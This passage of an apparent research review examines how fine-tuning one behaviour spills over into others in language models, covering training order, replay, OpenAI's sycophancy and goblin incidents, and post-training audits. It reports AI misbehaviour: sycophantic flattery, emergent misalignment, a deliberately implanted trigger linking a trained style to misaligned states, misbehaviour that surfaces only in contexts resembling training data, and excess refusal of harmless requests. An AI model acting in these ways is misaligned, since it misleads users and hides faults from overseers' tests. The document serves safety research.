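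This asymmetry looks more like a difference in training strength than like one behaviour controlling another. The first effect is 32 times the second, but dividing each by the intervention's effect on its own category gives 0.82 and 0.45, which differ by less than a factor of two. Almost every intervention in the table changed the other categories about as much as its own. All five categories involve the same decision, to refuse or to comply, and each removal seems to shift that decision by a different amount.

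The angles don't explain the results well either. The deceptive category has the smallest angle in Mistral-7B but some of the weakest effects, while in Gemma-2-9B it has the second-largest angle and nearly the strongest effects. The paper's appendix on its larger models reports that larger angles go with stronger effects in several of them, the opposite of the paper's main claim. Overlap does somewhat better. Its rank correlation with the size of the effects ranges from 0.16 to 0.46 in the three smaller models.

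The categories with the strongest effects also vary between models. Removing the NSFW subspace has the largest effects in Mistral-7B but makes Gemma-2-9B refuse slightly more. Sharma and colleagues repeated the study with sycophancy about geography, history, maths, science and matters of opinion. The opinion subspace had the broadest effects in Gemma-2-9B and the narrowest in Llama-3-8B. They compared categories only within refusal or within sycophancy, so the study can't show whether refusal affects sycophancy more than sycophancy affects refusal.

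### Persona vectors

A persona vector represents a character trait in a model's activations. Researchers compute it by prompting the model to show the trait and then to avoid it, and subtracting the average activations for the second set of answers from the average for the first. They can add the vector to the activations to steer the model, or measure how strongly a text activates it.

"Persona Vectors: Monitoring and Controlling Character Traits in Language Models" (2025) introduced persona vectors and used them to predict which traits a training set would shift. The method measures how much more strongly the training answers activate each trait's vector than the model's own answers to the same questions do. Its predictions can differ by direction because they combine the source trait's training data with the target trait's vector. For example, sycophantic answers might strongly activate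 the hallucination vector, while invented facts barely activate the sycophancy vector. The cosine between the two vectors is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference.

Later results show two limits of such forecasts. In the false-fact experiment by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, persona vectors gave two datasets about the same score, although one caused more misalignment. A single vector may also miss part of a trait. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained classifiers to detect sycophancy from the activations of a small Llama model. Their five sycophancy datasets fell into two groups, and a classifier trained on one group worked poorly on the other. This fits the EMERGE results, where harmful training affected some forms of sycophancy much more than others.

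Other studies steer with trait vectors and measure the side effects. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that adding a vector for nervousness also made a model more careless, with an effect 18% as large as the one on nervousness. The positive correlation between the two vectors is consistent with this, but it doesn't imply that a vector for carelessness would make the model nervous to the same degree. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) combined pairs of traits and found that they weakened each other only when steering could change both. Traits that a model showed by default stayed stable. The paper leaves open whether this pattern would survive fine-tuning.

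Removing a direction from the weight updates may not have the same effect as removing it from the activations. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) proves that steering and fine-tuning can produce different functions, so some changes are possible with one but not the other. In a practical example, Nadaf used prompts for reckless and cautious speakers to identify a small set of directions in the activations, then removed them from the activations throughout fine-tuning on harmful data. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. When Nadaf instead removed the same directions from the weight updates, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 26.7% without the change.

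The successful intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so it did not separate the spillover from that behaviour. Directions in activations can matter for whether a behaviour spreads, but these results do not provide an easier way to find out which trained behaviours affect which others.

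## Training objectives one after another, and whether the order matters

When a developer trains objectives in stages, each new stage can undo part of what the earlier ones achieved. If training behaviour A damages behaviour B more than training B damages A, a developer with a transfer map might limit the total damage by choosing a good order.

### An ordering rule

Suppose that each stage restores its own objective to a set level, whatever the earlier stages did to it. The damage that remains at the end is then only what later stages did to earlier objectives. If effects also add up, the total for an order is the sum of the map entries whose source comes after their target. On the invented map of warmth, refusal and calibration, the six possible orders give these totals:

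| Order | Effects of later stages on earlier ones | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth, refusal, calibration | −2 − 3 + 4 | −1 |
| Warmth, calibration, refusal | −3 − 2 + 1 | −4 |
| Refusal, warmth, calibration | −6 + 4 − 3 | −5 |
| Calibration, warmth, refusal | −10 − 2 + 1 | −11 |
| Refusal, calibration, warmth | +4 − 6 − 10 | −12 |
| Calibration, refusal, warmth | +1 − 10 − 6 | −15 |

Training for warmth comes first in the best order because it does the most damage, which the later stages repair. For any two objectives, the rule is to start with the one that harms the other more. With three or more objectives, these pairwise choices can form a cycle (A before B, B before C, C before A), in which case the developer has to compare whole orders.

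A good order helps only because the map is asymmetric. Each pair of objectives adds one of its two entries to an order's total, so if the two entries were equal for every pair, all orders would have the same total. An order and its reverse together use every entry once, and the entries of this map sum to −16, so a symmetric map with the same sum would give −8 for all six orders.

Restoring matters just as much, because the order would make no difference if each stage simply added its effects to whatever the model already did. Every behaviour would end at its starting score plus the sum of its column, including its own on-target effect, and that sum is the same in any order.

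The rule also leaves out the extra side effects of restoring a behaviour that earlier training weakened. Suppose refusal training normally has to raise refusal by 20 points. After warmth training has lowered refusal by 6 points, it has to raise it by 26. If its side effects grow in proportion, it will lower warmth by 2.6 points instead of 2.

### Two preference objectives in both orders

In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one objective and then another, in both orders, with four public preference datasets. After each stage, they scored both objectives by the share of test pairs on which the model favoured the better answer more strongly than the original model had. A score of 50% means no change on balance. The first-stage scores form a small transfer map for each dataset, so the rule can be checked against the final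 scores.

| Dataset | Objectives A and B | Effect of A on B | Effect of B on A | Final scores of A and B, A first | Final scores of A and B, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | −11.9 | −8.9 | 61.4, 57.8 | 59.7, 55.4 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | +1.2 | −4.7 | 80.1, 59.8 | 83.9, 57.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | +1.4 | +23.5 | 95.9, 58.7 | 95.4, 57.4 |
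| UltraFeedback | Instruction following, honesty | +34.3 | +35.8 | 87.8, 86.0 | 87.9, 84.1 |

Under the rule, the better order ends with helpfulness on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, verbosity on HelpSteer2, and honesty on UltraFeedback. That order has the higher sum of final scores in all four cases, by 4.1 points on HH-RLHF but only 1.0 to 1.8 on the others. Each order was trained only once, and each objective has at most about 1,000 test pairs, so the smaller differences could easily be noise.

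The rule is poor at predicting how much the order matters. On PKU-SafeRLHF it predicted an advantage of 22 points, but the actual advantage was 1.8. Helpfulness training on its own raised harmlessness by 23.5 points, but harmlessness training had already brought that score to 95.6%, which left little room for further gains.

Looking at only one order can also be misleading. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the two orders produced nearly the same final model. Training harmlessness second lowered helpfulness from 67.3% to 57.4%, while training helpfulness second preserved harmlessness but brought helpfulness to only 58.7%. The drop in helpfulness alone would have overstated the benefit of training harmlessness first.

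These results contradict the assumption that each stage restores its objective. On HH-RLHF, helpfulness training reached 66.1% when it came first but only 57.8% when it followed harmlessness training. Simple addition fits this dataset better, predicting 54.2% for helpfulness and 58.1% for harmlessness in either order. All four final scores are within 4 points of those figures. On PKU-SafeRLHF, however, addition predicts 68.7% for helpfulness, which is about 10 points too high, so neither assumption is reliable in general.

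On UltraFeedback, honesty and instruction following both improved, whichever was trained first. Training on instruction following raised honesty to 84.3%, slightly above the 82.4% from honesty training. The two sets of preferences probably reward much the same answers, so the two objectives may be training a single behaviour, rather than one behaviour spilling over into another.

Bhandari and colleagues also compared the direction of the second stage's training steps with the direction that would improve the first objective. All the cosines were between −0.007 and +0.028, and the researchers conclude that direct opposition between the objectives is probably not the main cause of the losses. The small cosines are weak evidence for this, because the adapter has 84 million weights and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.0001 in magnitude. Even −0.007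 is much further from zero than that. This most negative value came from training harmlessness after helpfulness on HH-RLHF, where the earlier objective lost the largest share of its gain.

### Safety and helpfulness in agents

Harmlessness also proved the more durable objective in AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open-weight models on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, the user tells the agent to increase a patient's dose of metformin but doesn't give the new dose, and a safe agent asks for it instead of guessing.

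Plaut trained the models with DPO for safety, for helpfulness, or for one and then the other. The persistence of safety is

[S(safety, then helpfulness) − S(helpfulness only)] / [S(safety only) − S(helpfulness only)]

where S is the safety score after the training in brackets. A value of 1 means that helpfulness training cost no safety, and 0 means that it undid all of the safety training. The average was 0.84. The same measure for helpfulness, when safety training came second, was only 0.11 or 0.04, depending on how far DPO let the model move. Safety training therefore decided most of the outcome in either position.

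One possible explanation is that the helpfulness training was weak, which Plaut considers unlikely but can't rule out. Before any of this training, the models already tended to act at the first opportunity. One judge gave them 2.2 to 2.7 out of 3 for helpfulness and only 1.4 to 1.7 for safety, so they had less room to improve in helpfulness. But safety training made the models less helpful, which left more room for improvement in the second stage, and that stage still had only a small effect.

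Across all the training sequences, models that gained more safety lost proportionally more helpfulness (R² = 0.77). Changing the order shifted a model's balance between the two without clearly improving the trade-off.

### Three ordinary tasks in six orders

Chat models often become less safe when developers fine-tune them on ordinary tasks. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code generation, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders. After each stage, they measured how many of 240 harmful requests the model complied with. No stage trained refusal, so nothing restored it. If the effects of the stages added up, the order would make no difference.

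The order made a large difference. Llama complied with 5.8% of the requests before training and with 19.6% to 52.1% afterwards, depending on the order. Mistral's compliance rose from 52.1% to between 57.9% and 76.2%. If each task had added as much in every position as it did when it came first, compliance would have reached 57.9% for Llama and 88.7% for Mistral in every order, more than any order produced.

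The next table shows why addition fails. The changes are in percentage points, and "last" gives the results of the two training orders that ended with the task.

| Task | Llama: change when first | Llama: change when last | Llama: rate after the task, any position | Mistral: change when first | Mistral: change when last | Mistral: rate after the task, any position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | +24.6 | −2.5, −14.2 | 20–30% | +7.1 | −15.0, −8.7 | 58–67% |
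| Summaries | +22.9 | −0.8, +5.8 | 22–34% | +16.2 | −1.2, 0.0 | 63–74% |
| Science questions | +4.6 | +12.9, +21.7 | 10–52% | +13.3 | +3.7, +8.4 | 65–76% |

Code training raised harmful compliance when it came first and lowered it when it came last. In a transfer map made from single training runs, code would be the most damaging source for Llama, yet the model's two safest training orders both end with code.

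Code training seems to pull the compliance rate towards a certain level rather than change it by a fixed amount. Llama's rate ranged from 6% to 39% before code training and was always between 20% and 30% afterwards. Training on summaries had a similar effect. Where this holds, the rate after each task is a better guide to ordering than the change the task causes, and the task with the lowest level should come last. Science questions don't fit this pattern on Llama. The rate after training on them was 10% when they came first and at least 35% when they came later.

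The best order for both models was science questions, summaries, then code. The rankings of the six orders were also similar, with a rank correlation of 0.89, so a developer might learn something from a small-scale test on another model. But even the best order more than tripled Llama's compliance with harmful requests.

### The effect of order on a third task

Siboni and Rostami tested whether their transfer map for task mixtures could also predict the effect of training order. They trained a model on two source tasks, one after the other, and measured its accuracy on a third. Both orders used the same examples. They predicted that putting the source with the better effect on the third task last would give higher accuracy than the reverse order, by half the difference between the two sources' effects.

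Training on definitions after critiques, instead of before, raised accuracy on multi-hop questions by 9.6 points on Qwen3-4B, close to the predicted 8.3. The results were similar on a smaller and a larger model. The prediction failed for the other four pairs of sources. Three showed no clear effect. In the fourth, which combined definitions with multiple-choice questions that have several correct options, the order predicted to be better lowered accuracy on causal explanations by 5.5 points.

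Siboni and Rostami chose three more pairs as placebos, expecting order to have no effect on them. They chose these pairs before measuring the effects of the sources, and only one pair turned out to have two sources with nearly equal effects. Order made no clear difference for that pair. One of the other two showed another reversal, of 4.1 points, and it also had definitions as a source and causal explanations as the target.

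The learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, changes how much the order matters. Developers usually lower it during training, so the last examples have less influence. When Siboni and Rostami kept it constant, the advantage of training on definitions last grew from 9.6 to 15.1 points. Two developers could therefore use the same data in the same order and get quite different spillover because their learning rates changed differently.

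### Training on everything together

A developer can avoid choosing an order by mixing the data for all objectives into one stage. This requires having all the data at the start, so it doesn't help someone who wants to add an objective to a finished model.

Joint training also doesn't remove a conflict between objectives. Plaut trained the agents on pairs ranked by the average of safety and helpfulness, and the resulting models showed the same trade-off as the others. Doing well on both was possible, because some agents in the training data did so, for example by using tools to look up missing information before they acted. The models may not have learned this because far fewer pairs were available for the combined objective.

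Mixing can also remove a useful order effect. Siboni and Rostami found that a model trained on critiques and then definitions scored 7.8 points higher on multi-hop questions than one trained on the same examples shuffled together.

### Replaying earlier data

Replay mixes a small sample of earlier training data into each later stage, so the model continues to train on the old objective while it learns the new one. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 stored examples to the 5,000 for each task. The stored examples were 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers.

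The experiment compared two ways of using the stored examples. The model learns either to imitate the stored answers or to match the scores that the original model gave to each possible next token, whether or not the original model behaved well. The table shows averages over three task orders. The harmless requests, such as how to kill a computer process, resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Mistral: complies with harmful requests | Mistral: refuses harmless requests | Llama: complies with harmful requests | Llama: refuses harmless requests |
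|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Tasks without replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 38.3% | 3.5% |
| Imitating stored answers | 1.0% | 28.0% | 1.2% | 24.9% |
| Matching the original model | 46.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 1.4% | 10.5% |

Imitation nearly eliminated harmful compliance but made both models refuse many more harmless requests. On a harder set of harmless requests, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 13.0% to 66.4%. This kind of replay is also refusal training, so it has spillover too. Matching the original model had much smaller side effects but preserved that model's faults. This worked for Llama, which was already fairly safe, but left Mistral complying with almost half of the harmful requests.

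With both methods together, task order had little effect on harmful compliance. Across all six orders, Mistral's final rate was between 6.2% and 8.8%, and Llama's was between 0.8% and 2.1%. The models learned the three tasks about as well as they did without replay. Adding 500 examples protected refusal far more effectively than finding the best order, but a developer who does this has to accept more unnecessary refusals.

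The mix of stored examples affects how often the model refuses harmless requests. When the stored examples contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, Mistral's refusal rate on the harder harmless requests fell by 11 to 15 points, while its compliance with harmful requests rose by 1 to 6 points. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested this on only two task orders.

### Penalties and restricted updates

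Another approach is to limit how training can change the model. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on mathematics, sentiment classification or code, with six methods for protecting what it had learned.

Elastic weight consolidation adds a penalty for moving weights that matter to safety:

loss = task loss + (λ/2) Σ F_i (θ_i − θ_i^safe)²

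Here θ_i is a weight, θ_i^safe is its value after safety training, and F_i estimates how sensitive the safety loss is to that weight. The constant λ sets the penalty's strength. Learning without forgetting instead penalises changes in the model's final internal activations on the new task's data, so it needs no stored safety examples.

Gradient projection stores safety examples but uses them only to check each training step. Let g be the gradient of the task loss and g_safe the gradient of the loss on the safety examples. If g · g_safe is negative, a step that improves the task will worsen safety, so the method replaces g with

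g − [(g · g_safe) / |g_safe|²] g_safe

To first order, the corrected step leaves the safety loss unchanged. If the product is positive, the method does not change the step. It therefore blocks harmful spillover onto safety while keeping any helpful spillover.

The first three result columns show the share of harmful requests the model complied with. The last column shows how many programming problems it solved after code training.

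| Method | Mathematics | Sentiment | Code | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Replay with an unlearning step | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 20.1% |
| Replay, matching the safe model's outputs | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Gradient projection | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Merging the weight changes from both stages | 16.0% | 2.2% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
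| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

The penalty on weights did worst. After mathematics training it barely protected safety, and it more than halved the model's success at programming. Awasthi and colleagues likewise found that keeping the weights close to their starting point does not reliably prevent spillover. The three methods with access to stored safety examples did best.

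Matching earlier outputs worked much better here than it did for Mistral in the six-order study, probably because Alssum and colleagues matched the outputs of a model they had just trained to be safe.

The ranking changes when the new data contains harmful examples. When they made up 10% of the data, compliance rose to between 7% and 17% under gradient projection. Learning without forgetting kept it below 5%, with an unnecessary refusal rate of at most 3.0%, compared with up to 16.1% for replay. But when the harmful share of the mathematics data reached 20%, compliance rose to 55.6% under learning without forgetting, while replay kept it at 3.5%. With 10% harmful examples, replaying 50 stored safety examples protected the model almost as well as replaying 250.

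*OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for training on several preferences in sequence. It splits the first stage's weight change into directions, ranks them by how much they contribute, and confines the second stage to directions that the first hardly used. Lin, Xu and colleagues tested the method on a Llama 3 model in both orders, measuring harmlessness as the share of safe replies to harmful requests and helpfulness as the share of comparisons the model's answers won.

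| Training | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.7% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Harmlessness only (DPO) | 90.4% | 35.9% | 63.1% |
| Helpfulness only (DPO) | 38.5% | 77.2% | 57.9% |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness then helpfulness | 88.1% | 71.1% | 79.6% |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness then harmlessness | 92.7% | 61.9% | 77.3% |

Lin and colleagues conclude from the similar averages that the method is robust to order, but the second order is 4.6 points better on harmlessness and 9.3 points worse on helpfulness than the first. The method also protected harmlessness better than helpfulness. Compared with training on one objective alone, harmlessness lost 2.3 points when helpfulness training followed it, while helpfulness lost 15.4 points when harmlessness training followed.

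The ordering rule also holds here. Harmlessness training alone lowered helpfulness by 14.1 points, and helpfulness training alone lowered harmlessness by 8.3, so harmlessness should come first. Results on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF also favour this order. The experiments are few and similar, using DPO on 7- or 8-billion-parameter models. A developer who cares much more about harmlessness than helpfulness might also prefer to train harmlessness last.

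### Earlier training can change the map

The six-order experiment showed that training on one task can change the effect of training on the next. Researchers can also create such a change deliberately. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher altered a small Qwen2.5 model so that training it to write in capital letters would also make it express a love of owls.

The researcher first trained an adapter that made the model write in capitals. They then froze the adapter and trained the model's own weights so that the model expressed a love of owls with the adapter attached and answered normally with it detached. After the researcher permanently removed the adapter, the model behaved normally. But when they trained a new adapter to make the model write in capitals, it started naming owls as its favourite animal. Examples in capitals had the same effect, but a system prompt asking for capitals did not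 produce it strongly.

The same method can link a trait, here a love of owls, to emergent misalignment. The researcher repeated the procedure with an adapter trained on bad financial advice. Training a new adapter on that advice then made the model choose owls 91.7% of the time. Two other harmful datasets that were not used to create the link produced rates of 64.2% and 74.2%. The link therefore seems to depend partly on a general misaligned state, not only on financial advice. The experiment did not test whether training the model to love owls would also make it misaligned.

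A variant of the method weakens links that already exist. In each of five rounds, the researcher trained an adapter on bad medical advice, then trained the weights underneath it so that the model answered unrelated questions as the original had. Afterwards, new harmful training spread less:

| New training data | Misaligned answers in the same subject, before and after the five rounds | Misaligned answers in other subjects, before and after the five rounds |
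|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 56% → 46% | 26% → 11% |
| Bad financial advice | 90.3% → 91.9% | 50.9% → 26% |
| Bad sports advice | 89.5% → 90.8% | 21.5% → 8.9% |

For finance and sports, the model learned the harmful behaviour as well as before, but the spillover fell by about half or more. By contrast, Nadaf's intervention on activations had stopped the spillover only by stopping the narrow behaviour too. The researcher did not check whether the treatment affected other aspects of alignment, so it may have side effects. A transfer map made before the treatment would overstate the spillover from bad financial advice by a factor of two.

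## Choosing what to re-test after training

Neither a good training order nor replay removes every side effect, so a developer still has to test the model after each round of training. No one can test every behaviour, and two cases at OpenAI show how the usual tests can miss a change.

### Two side effects in released models

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company began restoring the previous version three days after completing the release.

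OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained and tested the update. It combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. It also added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

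Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. It also ran safety tests, which mostly covered harm by malicious users, and a small trial with real users, and its experts tried the model by hand. The automated tests generally looked good and the trial users liked the model, but some experts said it felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the users' response over the experts' doubts. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk.

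The user trial was poorly suited to detecting the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training had rewarded the model for earning good ratings, so good ratings in the trial were partly the intended effect of training.

The sycophancy may not strictly have been spillover. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described unintended side effects of desirable qualities such as being supportive, which would be spillover. But if users tend to approve of flattery, the new reward trained flattery directly. The release needed a sycophancy test in either case.

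After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to training for "Nerdy", a personality that users could select. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", so the word was about 78 times as frequent in them as in other answers. When OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks, the reward for the Nerdy personality favoured those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets.

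OpenAI gave this reward only when the system prompt asked for the Nerdy personality. During training, however, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt as with it. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did.

### Why a release seldom shows the cause

OpenAI could trace the goblin habit because it had the rewards, the training answers and usage data for each personality. Even so, the habit could have spread in two ways. Training under one prompt may have changed the model's answers under all prompts, or the words may have entered later training data, since OpenAI found many examples containing them in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. To separate these explanations, someone would have to repeat the training without reusing any model-written answers.

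The cause is less clear for GPT-4o, and OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment". Each change had looked beneficial on its own. To find out which changes mattered, OpenAI would have to train versions with different combinations of them. Three changes allow eight combinations, and each would need several runs.

Outsiders usually see only the finished models. Comparing two releases shows the combined effect of all the training changes, so side effects in opposite directions can cancel. For example, OpenAI reports in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that the model handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol without refusing more harmless ones. In the replay experiments, training on refusals did make models refuse more harmless requests, but the two results are compatible because some other part of Astra's training may have offset that effect.

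A change in behaviour can also come from outside the weights. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had early access to a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the separate classifiers that screen for dangerous biology. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening, unlike earlier models under the same conditions. After SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. The variants in the assessment shared one underlying checkpoint and differed in their safeguards, so the missing refusals may have had nothing to do with training.

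Variants with all the production safeguards in place refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the gap. This is a good reason to test the model both with and without its outer safeguards.

### An audit that uses a map

Hunter and colleagues advise developers to repeat safety evaluations after any fine-tuning. A transfer map can help choose the tests, as one part of a wider audit:

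| Step | What it can find | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Test the known targets of the trained behaviour | Large effects that earlier experiments also found | A few tests, plus the training runs behind the map |
| Test recipients that many sources move | Common side effects, even if the map has no row for this source | A fixed set of tests after every training run |
| Test a random sample of other behaviours | Effects that nobody expected | Tests that will often find nothing |
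| Run the same tests on a copy trained on an equal amount of neutral data | Changes caused by fine-tuning itself | At least one more training run and another set of answers to score |

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to be more cooperative and uses the map of 24 traits to choose what to re-test. The known spillover targets are compliance with harmful requests, punitiveness, agreeableness and caring about the user. Self-preservation and claims of sentience are sensible additions, since many kinds of training raised them. Excluding cooperativeness itself, that leaves 17 traits, from which the developer draws six at random. If three of the 17 have changed, the sample has a 76% chance of including at least one of them.

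The sample has to be random because a developer who picks the remaining tests by hand will tend to choose tests for effects they already expect. Drawing a new sample after each round of training also means every behaviour eventually gets tested.

This audit covers 13 traits, including cooperation itself, which is tested to measure the on-target effect. Hunter and colleagues have about 150 test questions per trait, so each model would answer roughly 2,000. Testing the original model, three trained copies and three neutral copies would take about 14,000 answers, compared with 26,000 for all 24 traits. When a judge model scores the answers, the developer might as well test everything. The map saves more when the tests are expensive, such as long simulations with tools or ratings by people, or when the list contains hundreds of behaviours.

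The neutral copy should match the real run in number of examples, answer length and number of training steps. Neutral training alone can cause large drift, so the copy is worth training even though the developer can't ship it. In Qwen3.5-9B, neutral training shifted traits about half as much as typical spillover did.

A developer needs to compare the trained model with both the neutral copy and the original model. If compliance with harmful requests rises by 10 points in both the trained model and the neutral copy, rewriting the cooperation data probably won't help. But users will still get a model that is less safe than the original, so the developer has to repair it whatever the cause.

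### How many alarms to expect by chance

A map of 24 behaviours has 24 × 23 = 552 directed pairs. If training caused no spillover between any of them, testing each pair at the 5% level would still produce about 0.05 × 552 ≈ 28 false positives. Nearly all of these would be significant in only one direction, so they would look like asymmetric spillover.

An audit of one trained behaviour covers a single row of the map, or 23 pairs. It would produce 1.15 false alarms on average and, if the tests are independent, would have a 69% chance (1 − 0.95²³) of producing at least one.

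The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Each pair then has to pass at the 0.2% level for one row, or at the 0.009% level for the whole map. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real effects.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the measured one if nothing had changed. The researcher sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest and finds the highest rank k for which

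p_k ≤ 0.05 · k/m

The k smallest p-values then count as findings. Suppose ten tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.04, and five values above 0.05. Without a correction, there are five findings. Bonferroni leaves one, because only 0.001 is below 0.05/10 = 0.005. Benjamini–Hochberg leaves three, because the third p-value is below 3 × 0.05/10 = 0.015 and every larger p-value is above the threshold for its rank.

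No correction helps if the p-values don't account for differences between training runs. Training on the same data in a different random order can produce a somewhat different model, and one unusual run can shift many behaviours at once. Domingues and colleagues computed EMERGE's error bars by resampling the test questions, but trained each model only once on each dataset. They acknowledge that the true uncertainty is larger.

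Repeating the training often reduces the error in a score more than adding questions does. Suppose the score has a standard deviation of 3 points from differences between training runs and 2 points from the limited number of questions. The standard error from one run is then √(3² + 2²) = 3.6 points. Four times as many questions would reduce it to √(3² + 1²) = 3.2 points. Three runs with the original number of questions would reduce it to 3.6/√3 = 2.1 points, provided the errors are independent between runs.

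A strict correction for multiple testing is hard to pass with so few runs. With three trained and three neutral copies, a difference has to exceed 2.8 standard errors at the 5% level, and 7.0 after a Bonferroni correction for 23 tests. Testing in two stages is more practical. The developer first flags every behaviour that passes at the uncorrected 5% level, then trains new copies with new seeds and tests only the flagged behaviours on new questions. If training changed none of the behaviours, requiring a second significant result in the same direction reduces the expected number of false alarms from 1.15 to about 0.03.

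Missed effects matter too, especially for rare but serious behaviour. If a model does something dangerous once in 1,000 answers, a test with 100 answers has a 90% chance of missing it. Gupta and colleagues point to an earlier study that used more than 10,000 trials to detect rare events. A developer can't run that many trials for every behaviour, so the largest tests should go to those where even a small increase would be dangerous.

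### Why one misalignment score is not enough

An audit would take less work if it used a single score. Many studies of emergent misalignment report only the share of misaligned answers to the eight open questions from Betley and colleagues. Domingues and colleagues compared this score with EMERGE's eight behaviours in all 104 of their fine-tuned models.

The single score correlated at 0.84 with the average shift, so it was a good measure of overall damage, but it did not reliably show which behaviours had changed. Among the 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores, 68% differed by more than 0.20 of the headroom on at least one behaviour, and the median largest difference within a pair was 0.28. Re-testing one model on different samples of questions gave a difference of only 0.07, so noise can't explain most of the gap.

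Deception was the behaviour that differed most often. The single score explained 28% of the variation in deception, compared with 79% for anti-human sentiment. This is plausible because an open question about ruling the world gives a model a chance to express hostility but little reason to lie. Using an extended set of 56 questions reduced the unexplained variation across all behaviours only slightly, from 40.5% to 35.8%.

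The 1,317 pairs are about a quarter of all possible pairs, so many probably consist of two models that scored at or near zero. Models with high scores resembled each other more. The single score is therefore least informative when it is low, and most developers' models will have low scores.

Separate scores are only useful if each one measures what its name suggests. Gupta and colleagues got different misalignment rates from identical answers, partly depending on whether an answer exactly at the cut-off counted as misaligned. They also criticise judge prompts that use leading phrases, such as a statement that an answer might be harmful. A developer should therefore settle the judge's instructions and decide how to count borderline scores before training. If the judge model changes later, the new judge has to re-score the original model's saved answers.

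High agreement between judges and people doesn't guarantee a good test either. DeceptionBench had a reported human agreement of 97.1%, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the facts needed to decide whether an answer was deceptive. EMERGE's judges were also unreliable on deception, so a person should read a sample of the answers.

Gupta and colleagues consider evidence that a behaviour occurs enough to justify monitoring or further investigation, but they require an intervention and tests of other explanations for a claim about its cause. By this standard, a repeated alarm is enough reason to delay a release. The alarm is evidence about one behaviour's effect on another only after researchers compare the result with neutral training and check that the training data did not teach the second behaviour directly.

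### Changes that a map cannot predict

A map can't predict changes in behaviours that it leaves out, and no list of traits would have included the fondness for goblins that appeared in an OpenAI model. OpenAI began investigating after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation. Developers can look for such unexpected changes by comparing how often each word appears in the old and new models' answers. False alarms are an even bigger problem here, since testing 10,000 words at the 5% level would produce about 500 by chance.

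A map may also fail when the developer changes the training method or the model. Because results from supervised fine-tuning and GRPO agree only weakly, the developer should not use a map made with one to choose tests for the other. Changing the model is less of a problem if the training data stays the same, but the developer should use a larger random sample and larger recipient tests until they have repeated a few rows of the map with the new model.

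The most worrying thing a re-test can miss is misbehaviour that appears only in certain contexts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good data into the harmful data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting, in which the training prompts include instructions that make the bad behaviour acceptable. All three reduced or eliminated misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the prompts resembled the training data, the models still misbehaved, including in ways that were absent from that data.

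The gap was large in GPT-4o models trained on a mixture of insecure code and helpful conversations:

| Share of insecure code in the mixture | Misaligned answers to standard questions | Misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the code data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

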